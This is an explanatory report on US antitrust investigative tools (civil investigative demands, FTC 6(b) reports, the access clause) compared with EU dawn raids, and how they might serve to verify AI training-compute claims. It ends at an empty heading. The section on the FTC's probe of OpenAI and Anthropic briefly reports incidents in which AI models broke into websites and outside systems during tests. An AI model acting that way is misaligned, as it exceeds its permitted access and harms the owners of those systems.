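# How US antitrust agencies gather evidence without administrative dawn raids, and what compute verification could borrow

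## Dawn raids, the US agencies and claims about training compute

An administrative dawn raid is an unannounced inspection of business premises by a regulator acting under its own civil powers. Competition authorities use them to look for evidence of price-fixing cartels and abuses by dominant firms. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, can order one by its own decision. The two US agencies that enforce antitrust law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, lack this power and rely mostly on compulsory process, meaning legally binding demands for documents, answers, objects or testimony. They enter a company's offices against its will only in criminal cases, with a search warrant from a judge.

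The contrast has begun to matter outside antitrust because some governments now attach legal duties to the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and often only the developer knows that figure. A US regulator that wanted to check it would work under the same constitution as the FTC and the Antitrust Division and face many of the same limits.

### An inspection under EU law

Article 20 of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) gives the Commission its power. To use it, the Commission adopts a written decision that states the subject and purpose of the inspection, its starting date, the penalties for resistance and the company's right to go to the EU courts. The Commission must first consult the competition authority of the country concerned, but it does not need a judge's approval.

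If the company refuses entry, the national government must help the inspectors, with police where necessary, and some countries require a judge to authorise the use of force. The judge may check that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the Commission's file. Inspectors may enter a manager's home only if a national judge has authorised it in advance and the Commission reasonably suspects that business records relevant to a serious violation are kept there.

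On the premises, inspectors may examine and copy business records in any medium, seal rooms, and ask staff to explain facts and documents. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), inspectors will wait only briefly while the company consults its outside lawyers. They may search servers, cloud services, laptops and phones, including an employee's own phone if the employee uses it for work and has it on the premises. Their forensic copies can include deleted files that their software recovers. The company must also help with the search, and its staff may have to run commands on its systems, block user accounts, disconnect computers from the network and provide administrator access. If inspectors can't finish searching the data during the visit, the Commission can take a copy to Brussels in a sealed envelope and invite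 the company to watch the rest of the search there.

The Council of the European Union capped the fine for obstructing an inspection at 1% of a company's total turnover in the preceding business year. Obstruction includes refusing the inspection, producing incomplete records, giving misleading answers and breaking a seal, and the Commission considers that even negligent deletion of records may qualify. If a company keeps refusing, the Commission can add up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fines are €100 million and roughly €1.4 million a day. The maximum fine for the antitrust violation itself is 10% of turnover, or €1 billion in this example.

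### The Red Bull ruling

The difference between those two ceilings was a factor in a recent court test of the power. On 20 March 2023, Commission officials arrived at offices of the energy-drink maker Red Bull in Austria, France and the Netherlands. They stayed until 24 March and, according to the trade publication FoodBev, continued searching the data in Brussels until September. The Commission suspected that Red Bull had paid retailers to drop rival drinks, especially those in cans larger than 250 ml, run a campaign to disparage the larger cans, and agreed with other members of a trade association to limit sales of the larger cans. Red Bull called the raid a fishing expedition and asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the decision ordering it.

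In *Red Bull and Others v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court rejected Red Bull's challenge to a dawn raid. The judges held that at this early stage the Commission needs "sufficiently serious" indications of a violation, not proof. The Commission had an 80-page complaint from one of Red Bull's main competitors and five further submissions answering its questions, one of them 270 pages. Red Bull objected that the material came from a single interested rival and that nobody had checked it with the third parties it mentioned. The judges answered that such checks could have tipped off Red Bull and given it time to destroy evidence.

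Red Bull also argued that a written request for information would have been enough. The EU General Court's reply is probably the best general argument for dawn raids. A company that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine, but a much smaller one than it would face if a full answer exposed a violation. The judges therefore thought it very unlikely that Red Bull would have handed over incriminating material. They added that a power to demand documents is of little use if investigators can ask only for those they can already describe. The court reasoned from incentives and did not cite any evidence of how often companies actually hold documents back.

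The ruling also shows how late judicial control comes in the EU system. The court ordered the Commission to produce its evidence in October 2024, more than eighteen months after the raid, and Red Bull's side saw only a summary, given to lawyers who had signed a confidentiality undertaking. Companies can win such cases, though not easily. Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law* (2025), a law firm's bulletin, compares the ruling with challenges by the tyre maker Michelin and the fragrance company Symrise. Michelin won a partial annulment, covering a period for which the Commission lacked sufficiently serious indications. Red Bull has since appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, as MLex's *Red Bull sees appeal against European Commission raid published* (2026) reported.

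### Two US agencies and two tracks

The Antitrust Division brings both criminal and civil cases. It uses the Sherman Act of 1890 to prosecute price fixing, bid rigging (where competitors agree who will win a tender) and agreements to divide up markets. Individuals can go to prison for these offences. Its civil suits can seek, for example, to stop a merger or end a monopolist's exclusionary contracts. The FTC, which Congress created in 1914, has only civil powers. It acts against unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices toward consumers, and it refers evidence of crimes to the Justice Department. The two agencies share merger review and agree on which of them takes each case.

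The tools available depend largely on whether the agencies take the civil or criminal track. In civil matters, both agencies can issue a civil investigative demand (CID), a written demand made before a lawsuit that only a court can enforce. The FTC can also order a company to file a special report answering set questions, and either agency can delay a merger by asking for more information. In criminal matters, the Division's prosecutors use grand jury subpoenas, which are demands for documents or testimony made in the name of the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. They can also ask a judge for a search warrant.

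Only a search warrant lets investigators enter a company's premises without its consent. The closest civil equivalent is the access clause in section 9 of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC examine and copy the documents of a company under investigation, but the agency has to go to court if the company refuses. Warrants are fairly rare in antitrust cases, though the Division still uses them. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's survey of 31 jurisdictions, reports that the Justice Department searched the premises of semiconductor companies in early 2026 on suspicion of price fixing.

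### Handing over records and opening the door

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution underlies this arrangement. It bars the government from searching people or their property, or taking their things, without good justification. A judge may issue a search warrant only on probable cause, which in a criminal case means solid grounds to believe that evidence of a crime is in the place to be searched. The warrant must describe that place and the things officers may take. The amendment protects businesses as well as households. Officials generally need a warrant to enter the private areas of a company's building without consent, although courts have made exceptions for some heavily regulated trades.

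A demand for records intrudes less than a search, and officials stay outside the company's offices. Before the company hands anything over, its own employees look for the documents, its lawyers withhold material protected by attorney-client privilege, and it can negotiate the scope or object before a judge if the demand seems too broad. In a search, officials read documents before the company's lawyers can object, and they may also see a good deal that has nothing to do with the case. US courts therefore do not require probable cause to enforce a demand for records. Broadly, they ask whether the agency has authority over the subject, whether the material is relevant and whether the burden is reasonable.

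This leniency toward written demands has a drawback for the agency, because the company under suspicion does the searching and learns from the demand roughly what the agency is after. If its employees overlook something, whether by accident or on purpose, the agency may never find out. The General Court had much the same weakness in mind when it accepted that a written request would not have been enough in Red Bull's case.

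Gidley and Sokol (2026), who criticise the European approach, argue in *Procedural Fairness in Antitrust Enforcement* that a warrant puts an independent person between the investigator and the target before the intrusion happens. A court that reviews a raid years later can correct an obvious abuse, but it cannot undo the disruption, and by then the investigators have built their case on what they read. Gidley and Sokol concede that surprise reduces the risk that companies destroy documents, and that prosecutors sometimes meet the standard for a warrant easily. Both have ties to White & Case, a law firm with a large antitrust defence practice, so their sympathy for companies under investigation is unsurprising. They also criticise the US system, in which they think a grand jury's power to ask for information can be practically unlimited.

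The dispute also divides Europe. In the United Kingdom and most EU member states, a judge reviews the most intrusive raids beforehand, according to Mondaq's *What's Happening In Dawn Raids Across Europe?*, a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. The European Commission is the exception. The EU's courts have found its practice compatible with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, but according to the briefing, that position is under growing pressure as inspectors reach further into phones and private messages.

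Prior approval does not have to alert the target either. A judge normally hears an application for a search warrant without the target present, and the target learns of it when the officers arrive. In November 2025 a British tribunal granted the competition authority a warrant for the home of a managing director. According to A&O Shearman, he had falsely denied during a raid on his company that he used his personal phone for work. US prosecutors can also carry out surprise searches with a judge's approval, but the US antitrust laws provide no civil counterpart. An agency that is not investigating a crime and only wants to know whether a company has told it the truth has to ask in writing.

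### Why anyone would check a compute figure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Lawmakers use it because it roughly indicates how capable a model might be and because developers can estimate it before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models above 10²⁶ operations.

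A threshold of this kind gives a developer near it a reason to understate its training compute. Outsiders can estimate the figure, but they cannot determine it from the finished model, and their estimates depend on assumptions about hardware and training time that only the developer can confirm. A developer could also undercount without lying. Training usually starts with a long main run, followed by fine-tuning on narrower material and then reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. The California legislature chose to count all of these stages, so a developer that accurately reported its main run but left out the rest could wrongly place itself below the threshold.

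Compute verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether a statement about training compute is true and complete. Completeness is likely to be harder to check. If a regulator knows that a training run took place, it can demand the records of that run and compare them with the reported total. If the developer never mentioned the run, the regulator would have to ask for documents it does not know exist, a problem similar to the one the EU General Court described.

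Large training runs are difficult to hide completely. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so developers spread the work over tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. This creates purchase orders, electricity bills and usage logs, and if the developer rents its chips, another company holds some of these records. A cartel meeting in a hotel bar may leave no comparable records. A compute regulator may therefore not need surprise as often as a cartel investigator does, and written demands may work better for it.

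How far could a US regulator check a developer's compute claim with the tools the FTC and the Antitrust Division already use, and what would it need from other laws?

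## Civil investigative demands

A civil investigative demand (CID) lets either US antitrust agency require documents, written answers or testimony before it has decided whether to sue, without a judge's prior approval. The Antitrust Division and the FTC issue CIDs under separate statutes. Congress passed them eighteen years apart, and they now differ in only a few respects.

### How the Justice Department got the power

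The FTC has been able to demand records from companies since 1914. Until 1962 the Justice Department had no such power in civil cases. It could compel evidence through a grand jury if it suspected a crime, or through the courts once it had filed a lawsuit, but not while it was still investigating whether a company had broken the law.

In *Authorizing the Attorney General to Compel the Production of Documentary Evidence* (1961), the Senate Judiciary Committee found fault with every alternative. The Justice Department could ask companies to cooperate, but enforcement would then depend on the suspects' cooperation, and the head of the Antitrust Division gave the committee many examples of refusals. It could use a grand jury, which the committee thought a harsh way to collect evidence for a civil case. The Supreme Court had also held, in *United States v. Procter & Gamble* (1958), that prosecutors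 abuse the grand jury if they use it with no intention of bringing criminal charges. The Department could ask the FTC to investigate on its behalf, but that would slow the case down and tie up the FTC's staff. Or it could sue on thin evidence and hope to find the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties to a lawsuit. The federal judiciary's policy body had objected to that too, because it did not want the government to sue just to find out whether it had a case.

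The committee expected the new power to benefit some suspected companies as well. If officials could read the documents before suing, they might find that their suspicion was wrong and drop the case, sparing the company the expense of a lawsuit. The FTC's chairman made a similar point from his agency's experience.

Even so, the idea took seven years to become law. An advisory committee to the Attorney General proposed it in March 1955, and the first bill followed that July, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Civil Process Act of 1962 (P.L. 87-664)*, which lists the bills, reports and debates behind the Act. The Senate passed a version in 1959, but the House did not act on it. Congress's *Antitrust Civil Process Act* became law on 19 September 1962.

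Under the original Act, the Department could demand documents but not answers or testimony. It could send demands only to companies under investigation, not to individuals or other companies. The Senate's 1961 draft would have covered any company that might hold relevant documents, so Congress must have added the restriction to companies under investigation before the final vote.

### The 1976 amendments and the FTC's version

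Congress removed most of these limits on 30 September 1976, in a law that also created the modern system of merger waiting periods. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Civil investigative demands*, the Department gained the power to send recipients written questions and take their testimony. It could also send demands to individuals, to recipients abroad and to anyone who might hold relevant material, whether or not they were under investigation. Congress confirmed that the Department could investigate a merger while the companies were still preparing it. To balance these wider powers, Congress gave recipients some of the protections that parties have in civil lawsuits.

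The extension to third parties is probably the most useful of these changes for checking what a company says about itself. Customers, suppliers and trading platforms often hold copies of records that a suspect might lose or leave out, and they have less reason to protect the suspect. If an AI developer rents its chips, the cloud company that owns them would be an obvious recipient of a demand.

Congress gave the FTC its own CID power in 1980, in section 20 of the FTC Act. The power at first covered only unfair or deceptive practices, and in those investigations the FTC had to follow the CID procedure instead of using its older powers to demand records and reports. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress extended the FTC's CIDs in 1994 to antitrust violations and to "tangible things" (physical objects).

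### Issuing and serving a demand

Only the Attorney General or the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Antitrust Division can issue a civil investigative demand (CID) for the Justice Department. At the FTC, a commissioner must sign each CID, acting under a Commission resolution. Section 20 of the FTC Act bars commissioners from delegating the signature, so staff cannot send a CID on their own authority.

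Officials at either agency need "reason to believe" that the recipient may have documents or information relevant to the investigation. This is a low bar, because they don't need to suspect the recipient of wrongdoing. The European Commission, by comparison, needed sufficiently serious indications of a violation before it could send inspectors to Red Bull.

However, a CID must state the conduct under investigation and the law it may have broken, which limits what the agencies may investigate. An official who was merely curious about a developer's training compute could not send one. The official would need a theory of how a false compute figure broke antitrust law or, at the FTC, was an unfair or deceptive practice.

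When demanding documents, the agency must describe each class of them clearly enough for the company to tell what falls within it. It must also allow a reasonable time to collect the material and name the custodian, the official who will receive it and be responsible for its use. Written questions must be just as clear and have a deadline. A demand for testimony gives the date, time and place and names the investigator who will conduct the examination.

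Officials can describe a class of documents without knowing that any particular document exists. They could, for example, ask a developer for the logs of every training job that used more than 1,000 chips in a given year. The demand would cover such a job even if the developer had never mentioned it. This partly answers the EU General Court's worry that investigators can only ask for documents they can already describe. But officials have to choose the right category, and the company still searches its own files.

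An investigator can serve a civil investigative demand by handing it to an executive, leaving it at the company's principal office or sending it by registered or certified mail. A US marshal can also serve the Justice Department's demands. Both agencies can serve recipients abroad under the rules for foreign service in civil lawsuits, but a US court can enforce the demand only if it has jurisdiction over the recipient. Delivering a demand at a company's offices does not give the officer a right to inspect them.

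### Negotiation, production and the sworn certificate

A company that receives a broad demand usually talks to the agency's lawyers before going to court. Officials can extend the deadline in writing, and the two sides often agree on whose files the company will search and for which years. The FTC's rules (16 CFR Part 2) require the recipient to discuss its objections with staff before filing a formal petition.

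If the talks fail, the company normally has 20 days from service to petition for a change, or until the deadline in the demand if that comes sooner. Investigators can also extend this period. A recipient of a Justice Department demand petitions a federal district court directly. A recipient of an FTC demand must petition the Commission, which seems less independent because one of its members signed the demand. Filing a petition can pause the deadline for the disputed parts, but the company must comply with the rest in the meantime.

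Congress wrote the production rules with paper documents in mind. Unless the company and the agency agree otherwise, the company makes the documents available at its principal place of business, where officials can inspect and copy them. This is the closest a CID comes to a site visit, but the officials see only what the company has set out for them and have no right to search for more. The company can also supply copies if the agency agrees in writing.

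When a company produces documents, someone who knows how it assembled them must certify under oath that it has produced everything in its possession or control that the demand covers. The people responsible for written answers must swear a similar oath. If the company objects to a question, it must give its reasons in place of an answer.

The certificate is directly relevant to whether a compute claim is complete. A named person swears that nothing is missing and can be prosecuted for a deliberate lie. But that person may depend on what colleagues report, and may honestly certify a search that missed something. The oath also covers only what the demand describes. An agency that doubts the certificate can question witnesses or ask a third party for its copies, but it cannot check the company's servers itself.

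### Testimony

In an oral examination, investigators can ask follow-up questions, and lawyers have less time to polish the answers than they do with written ones. The witness testifies under oath while a stenographer records the testimony. Investigators must exclude everyone else except the witness's lawyer and the officer who administers the oath. The lawyer may advise the witness in confidence and object on the basis of a legal right or privilege, but may not otherwise interrupt. If the witness refuses to answer, the agency has to ask a court to order the witness to answer.

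Witnesses can invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. The government can then use a separate procedure to compel the testimony by promising not to use it against the witness in a criminal case. After testifying, the witness may read the transcript and correct it, giving a reason for each change. In a dispute over training compute, the most useful witness would probably be an engineer who ran the training jobs, since an executive may know only the total that staff reported.

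### Confidentiality

The custodian takes physical possession of the material and controls who sees it. Under the U.S. Code's *Custodian of documents, answers and transcripts*, outsiders cannot examine what the Justice Department has collected unless the company consents. People the Department hires to help with antitrust enforcement count as insiders, so it could presumably have an outside computing expert examine the material. CID material is also exempt from public records requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

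Several exceptions weaken the protection. Both agencies can use the material in their own cases and disclose it to Congress. The Justice Department can pass copies to the FTC on written request. The department can also put the material before a grand jury, so a company that answers a civil demand may be supplying evidence for a criminal case. Once the matter ends, the company can ask for its originals back, but the agencies keep their copies.

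The FTC can share more widely. It may give copies to other federal and state law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep the material confidential and use it only for official law enforcement. It can also share some consumer-protection material with foreign agencies, but not antitrust material. Sharing with states could matter for compute verification because California has its own law on frontier AI. If the FTC obtained training records in a consumer-protection case, it could in principle give copies to California's attorney general.

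These rules give a developer some assurance that competitors will not read its training records. They also mean the public would not normally learn whether a compute claim was true unless the agency brought a case or published its findings.

### Refusal and destruction

Neither CID statute sets a fine for simply refusing to comply, whereas EU law sets one for obstructing an inspection. If a court orders compliance and the company disobeys, a judge can punish it for contempt.

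However, the Senate Judiciary Committee's bill made it a crime to remove, conceal, destroy, alter or falsify documents covered by a CID to avoid compliance, with a maximum penalty of a $5,000 fine, five years in prison or both. Congress put the offence in section 1505 of the federal criminal code, where the maximum prison term for obstructing a CID is still five years. That clause covers only demands under the Antitrust Civil Process Act. In an FTC investigation, prosecutors can instead use a broader clause of the same section on obstructing proceedings before a federal agency.

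The CID offence covers documents that are already "the subject of" a demand. Someone who shreds a file the week before the demand arrives may be guilty of another obstruction offence, but prosecutors would have to prove it without a written demand identifying the file.

### The two powers compared

| | Justice Department (15 U.S.C. 1311–1314) | FTC (15 U.S.C. 57b-1 and 16 CFR Part 2) |
|---|---|---|
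| Subject | Civil antitrust investigations | Antitrust violations and unfair or deceptive practices |
| Documents | Yes | Yes |
| Written answers | Yes, under oath | Yes, under oath; the FTC can also demand written reports |
| Testimony | Yes, under oath | Yes, under oath |
| Physical objects | Only objects that someone has already obtained through discovery in litigation | Yes |
| First place to object | Federal district court | The Commission |
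| Entry and search | No | No |

The FTC is therefore the only one of the two agencies with a general power to demand physical objects. The Justice Department's exception comes from a 1980 amendment that let it demand the products of discovery in other litigation, which Congress defined to include a "thing" or the results of an inspection of land or other property. If two companies had already fought a lawsuit over a data centre, the Department might be able to obtain what their experts found there, but it could not use a CID to order a new inspection.

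The wording of the FTC's power seems broad enough to cover an AI chip or a storage drive. The FTC could not learn from one chip how many others a developer used or for how long, so logs and purchase records would usually be more informative. Both statutes define documentary material to include records, communications and tabulations, which should cover most of these logs and records.

Neither statute lets officials enter a company's premises and search them, even after the company has refused a demand. The agency can go to court to enforce the CID, but the court's order directs the company to produce the material.

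### The egg-price investigation

The Justice Department used these powers in a recent civil investigation of egg producers. In early 2025, when US egg prices reached record highs, *Justice Department opens antitrust probe into egg price spike* (Chipman, Sisco and Nylen, 2025) reported that the Department's civil antitrust staff were investigating whether large producers had colluded. Cal-Maine Foods, the country's largest producer, said in a quarterly report that it had received a CID in March 2025 (Food Processing, *Cal-Maine Foods Investigated by DOJ Over Egg Prices*, 2025).

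About fifteen months later, on 29 June 2026, the Department and 17 states sued Cal-Maine and two other producers, Versova and Hickman's Egg Ranch, and filed proposed settlements at the same time. The alleged scheme ran from June 2022 to March 2025, according to Casey, Speegle and McLeod in *Egg Price-Fixing Settlements Signal DOJ's Intensifying Focus on Commodity Benchmark Manipulation*.

The case concerned a benchmark, the daily egg price quotations published by a market-reporting company called Urner Barry. Buyers and sellers base the price of billions of eggs a year on these quotations. Urner Barry takes account of bids on spot markets, including an exchange called the Egg Clearinghouse. The Justice Department accused the producers of agreeing to flood the market with bids, many of them in the hours before Urner Barry published its quotations and some of them unlikely to lead to a trade.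 The producers also allegedly agreed to buy some eggs at premium prices.

The Department alleged that the quotations fell significantly from their peak after the producers learned of the investigation and were told to preserve documents in March 2025. If the notice caused the fall, it stopped the conduct more than a year before the Department sued. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it, because bird flu had also been disrupting the egg supply.

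The producers agreed to pay $3.3 million and donate 53 million eggs (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Egg producers will pay $3.3M and donate 53 million eggs*). Under the proposed settlements, they may not discuss their bidding strategies with competitors and must appoint antitrust compliance officers. The terms last five years, and the Department needed a federal judge in Iowa to approve them after a public comment period. According to PYMNTS, Versova denied breaking the law and said it had settled to focus on its business.

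Cal-Maine, the largest of the three producers, disclosed that the Department had used a CID on it. When the Department announced the case, it did not say which process it had used on the other two. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ and States Settle Egg Price-Fixing Allegations With Civil Conduct Remedies* points out that the Department could have treated the matter as a crime. By proceeding civilly, the Department gave up search warrants, and with them the chance to surprise the producers.

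Surprise may have mattered less here than in a typical cartel case, because companies that bid on an exchange leave records outside their own offices, and investigators can compare the bids with the times the quotations appeared. The Department has not explained how it built the case, so it is hard to know how much it relied on these records and how much on internal messages. The bids alone would not have proved an agreement, whereas a developer's complete usage logs might be nearly enough to establish a compute figure.

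### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC is already using CIDs on AI developers, although in a consumer-protection investigation, not an antitrust case. The investigation became public on 30 September 2026, when *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency had launched it earlier that year. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading US developers, and METR is an independent research group that both have used to analyse safety incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The investigation followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into websites and other outside systems during tests.

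On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic CIDs of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Curi's source, a person familiar with the investigation, said the FTC would later send demands to third-party AI organisations. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the two October demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

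The request for marketing materials makes sense in a deception case, where staff compare what a company told its customers with what its files show. They could check a public statement about training compute the same way if they had grounds to think it deceptive. Curi does not list training compute among the subjects of the October demands.

The plan to send demands to third parties could hinder outside verification. If a developer hires an independent group to check its work, the FTC can demand that group's files too. The files could help the agency test the developer's account, but a developer that expects this may tell its reviewers less, particularly if outside review is voluntary.

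Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. They would testify to FTC investigators, although some coverage of the earlier demands had suggested they would testify to Congress. According to Infobae, the agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but it did not name the Anthropic executives or confirm whether anyone at OpenAI had received one. Anthropic filed to go public the same day and warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. OpenAI has said that it will work constructively with the FTC. As of 4 November 2026, the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or given a date for the testimony.

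## The FTC's special reports and its power of access to company records

Congress gave the FTC two powers in 1914, long before the CID existed. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can order companies to file reports answering set questions, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. This power would suit an official who wanted to know about a developer's training compute but had no theory of a violation. The second power, the access clause in section 9, comes closer to a right of inspection than anything in the CID statutes.

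### Reports without suspicion

Section 6, in the *Commerce and Trade* title of the U.S. Code, covers any person or company whose business affects commerce, except banks, some other lenders and common carriers such as railways. The FTC can study insurers only if a congressional committee asks it to. None of these exceptions seems to apply to AI developers, cloud companies or chip makers.

The FTC may ask about a company's organisation, business, conduct, practices, management and relations with other companies. That list would easily cover a question about how many operations a developer used in training, and on whose chips. The Commission chooses the form of the report, decides whether the company must swear to it and sets a deadline, which must be reasonable.

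The commissioners vote on 6(b) orders, but one commissioner can sign a CID under an existing resolution. The FTC has confirmed that its rules for investigations also apply to 6(b) studies. As with a CID, a recipient must discuss its objections with staff before it petitions the Commission, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023) normally require the first meeting within 14 days.

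Section 6(b) also allows annual reports, so the FTC could in principle ask developers for compute figures every year. Congress has been wary of standing programmes like this. The FTC's line-of-business programme once collected companies' financial data separately for each of their activities. In 1980 Congress limited those data to statistical uses and barred the FTC from disclosing them, even to other federal agencies, in a way that identified a particular establishment. A similar restriction would defeat the purpose of compute verification, because a regulator would need to act on one company's figure.

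### The 2024 orders on AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC voted 3–0 to send 6(b) orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether large cloud companies were using investments in AI developers to weaken competition. The study covered three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The investments came to more than $19 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft Face FTC Inquiry on AI Partners* (2024).

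The FTC asked for the agreements and the strategic reasons behind them. It also asked how the partnerships worked in practice, including who had oversight rights, how the partners decided on product releases and what they discussed at regular meetings. Other questions covered market shares and competition for the resources that AI development needs. The companies also had to hand over information they had given to other governments on the same topics. They had 45 days from receiving the order to respond.

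The study's design would suit questions about compute. The FTC could compare answers because it sent orders to both sides of each partnership. A regulator could likewise ask a developer how many chip-hours it had used and ask its cloud provider how many it had supplied. The question about other governments would also be useful, since a developer might already have reported its training compute under the EU's AI Act. If the developer had given the EU and the FTC different totals, the FTC would have a reason to investigate.

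The FTC took much longer to publish findings than to collect the answers. The FTC (2025) released a staff report on the partnerships on 17 January, nearly a year after it sent the orders. Officials can read the answers as they arrive, so they don't have to wait for the report. Even so, a training run that takes a few weeks could finish before the developer's answer was due.

### The 2025 orders on companion chatbots

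The FTC used section 6(b) again in September 2025, this time to study how chatbots that act as companions affect children and teenagers. The commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC said 6(b) studies have no "specific law enforcement purpose".

The FTC asked how the companies make money from user engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. It also asked how they approve chatbot characters, test for harm before and after release, protect children, inform parents and enforce their own age limits. A compute regulator might similarly ask a developer to describe its internal practices, such as how it counts operations and which training stages it includes.

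More than a year later, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the chatbot study. In January 2026, a lawyer at Normand, a firm that had sued Character Technologies and Google over a teenager's suicide, filed a freedom-of-information request with the FTC. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reported that he asked for the agency's assessments of the risks to children and its communications with the companies.

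Section 6(f) lets the FTC publish information in the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information. A developer would probably claim that its exact training compute was confidential, and might well succeed. As with CID material, the FTC could still share the figure in confidence with other law enforcement agencies. It can also report to Congress and recommend new laws, so a 6(b) study of how developers count compute could help Congress decide what a verification law should require.

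### Late answers and false ones

If a company misses the deadline for a report, the FTC can send it a notice of default. Under section 10 of the FTC Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, the company then has 30 days before a daily penalty begins. With a deadline of 45 days, a company could withhold the report for at least 75 days without owing a penalty. The government has to sue to collect the penalty.

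Congress set the penalty at $100 a day in 1914. The FTC last adjusted it for inflation in January 2025, from $680 to $698 (Federal Register, 2025), and it was still $698 in July 2026 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The Federal Maritime Commission (2026) kept its own penalties at 2025 levels on the advice of the White House budget office, because there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026. The FTC's figure probably stayed the same for that reason.

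A company that refused to comply for a year after the penalty began would owe about $255,000. In the earlier example, the maximum penalty for refusing a European inspection was roughly €1.4 million a day. A large AI developer could easily treat the American penalty as a business expense.

Under section 9, the FTC can also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order requiring the company to file the report. Disobeying that order is contempt of court and also a crime under section 10, punishable by up to one year in prison. This remedy takes longer than the daily penalty but gives a 6(b) order much more force.

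Lying in a report carries heavier penalties than filing it late. Anyone who willfully makes a false statement of fact in a required report faces a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to three years in prison, or both. The same penalties apply to willfully falsifying a company's records or leaving out entries needed to make them full and true. As written, this could cover an engineer who deliberately kept a training run out of the company's records. But prosecutors would have to prove intent, so an honest undercount would not be a crime.

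The FTC can therefore make a 6(b) order harder to evade by wording it carefully. The order could define training compute, list the stages that count and require a separate entry for every run above a certain size. A developer that left out its reinforcement learning could not then claim to have misunderstood the question. The FTC would still need another way to learn that an entry was missing. One possibility is section 8 of the Act, which requires other government departments to give the FTC their records on a company if the President directs them to.

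### What the access clause allows

Section 9 lets the FTC obtain documents in two ways. It can issue a subpoena, a formal order to produce documents or give testimony. It can also use the access clause, under which it "shall at all reasonable times have access to" the documentary evidence of a company under investigation, and may examine and copy it.

The clause grants access to documents and does not mention premises, though read on its own it could describe officials arriving at a company's offices during business hours and asking to see the files. The European Commission's inspectors can search rooms, seal them and question the staff they find there, but the clause gives FTC officials none of these rights. If a company refuses access, the Attorney General has to ask a federal court to order compliance, so the FTC loses any element of surprise.

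The clause is also limited to "documentary evidence". The Supreme Court gave those words a narrow meaning in *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the leading case on the access clause.

### FTC v. American Tobacco

In August 1921 the Senate passed a resolution directing the FTC to investigate the tobacco trade, especially the prices that growers received. The FTC also had complaints that American Tobacco and P. Lorillard, two large manufacturers, were controlling the prices at which other businesses resold their products. It demanded every letter and telegram that American Tobacco had exchanged with its wholesale customers during 1921. It demanded the same from Lorillard, plus the company's correspondence with its salesmen and trade associations.

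The companies refused, and the government asked a federal court to compel them. According to the lower court's ruling, which vLex reproduces, the FTC claimed a right to "full and complete access" to all their documentary evidence. The companies, which handled thousands of letters a month, objected to the disruption. The lower court sided with them, and so did the Supreme Court. Its decision was unanimous, according to *Administrative Power of Investigation* (1947), a law journal article.

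Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, began with the Fourth Amendment. He refused to believe that Congress had meant to let an agency "sweep all our traditions into the fire" by going on fishing expeditions through private papers. He held that Congress would have to use the most explicit language to grant such a power, and that section 9 did not do so. He did not decide whether Congress could grant it at all.

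Holmes then reasoned from the wording that the clause gives access to documents that are evidence, and that the FTC cannot call for every document to find out which ones are. It must show some ground for thinking that the documents contain evidence, and its demand must be reasonable. He thought this would hold even if the FTC had opened its investigation based on substantial sworn evidence.

As far as Holmes could tell, the tobacco companies would have produced the papers they considered relevant. He accepted that their judgment might not be final, but he wanted the FTC to offer some evidence that it was wrong. A compute regulator that suspected a company had left out a training run would face the same demand, and the best evidence might be in the records it was asking to see. It would then need information from elsewhere, such as a cloud provider's invoices or a former employee.

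The U.S. Supreme Court later became more willing to enforce agencies' demands, notably in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), but that case concerned reports to the FTC, not the access clause. *American Tobacco* may also leave room for new legislation. Holmes thought the question would be different if the state that granted a company's charter had given its own commission a power to inspect. He also distinguished ordinary companies from railways, whose affairs the law could treat as public. Congress had not treated tobacco companies' affairs that way, nor has it done so for AI developers.

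### The 1957 bill and the Philadelphia records

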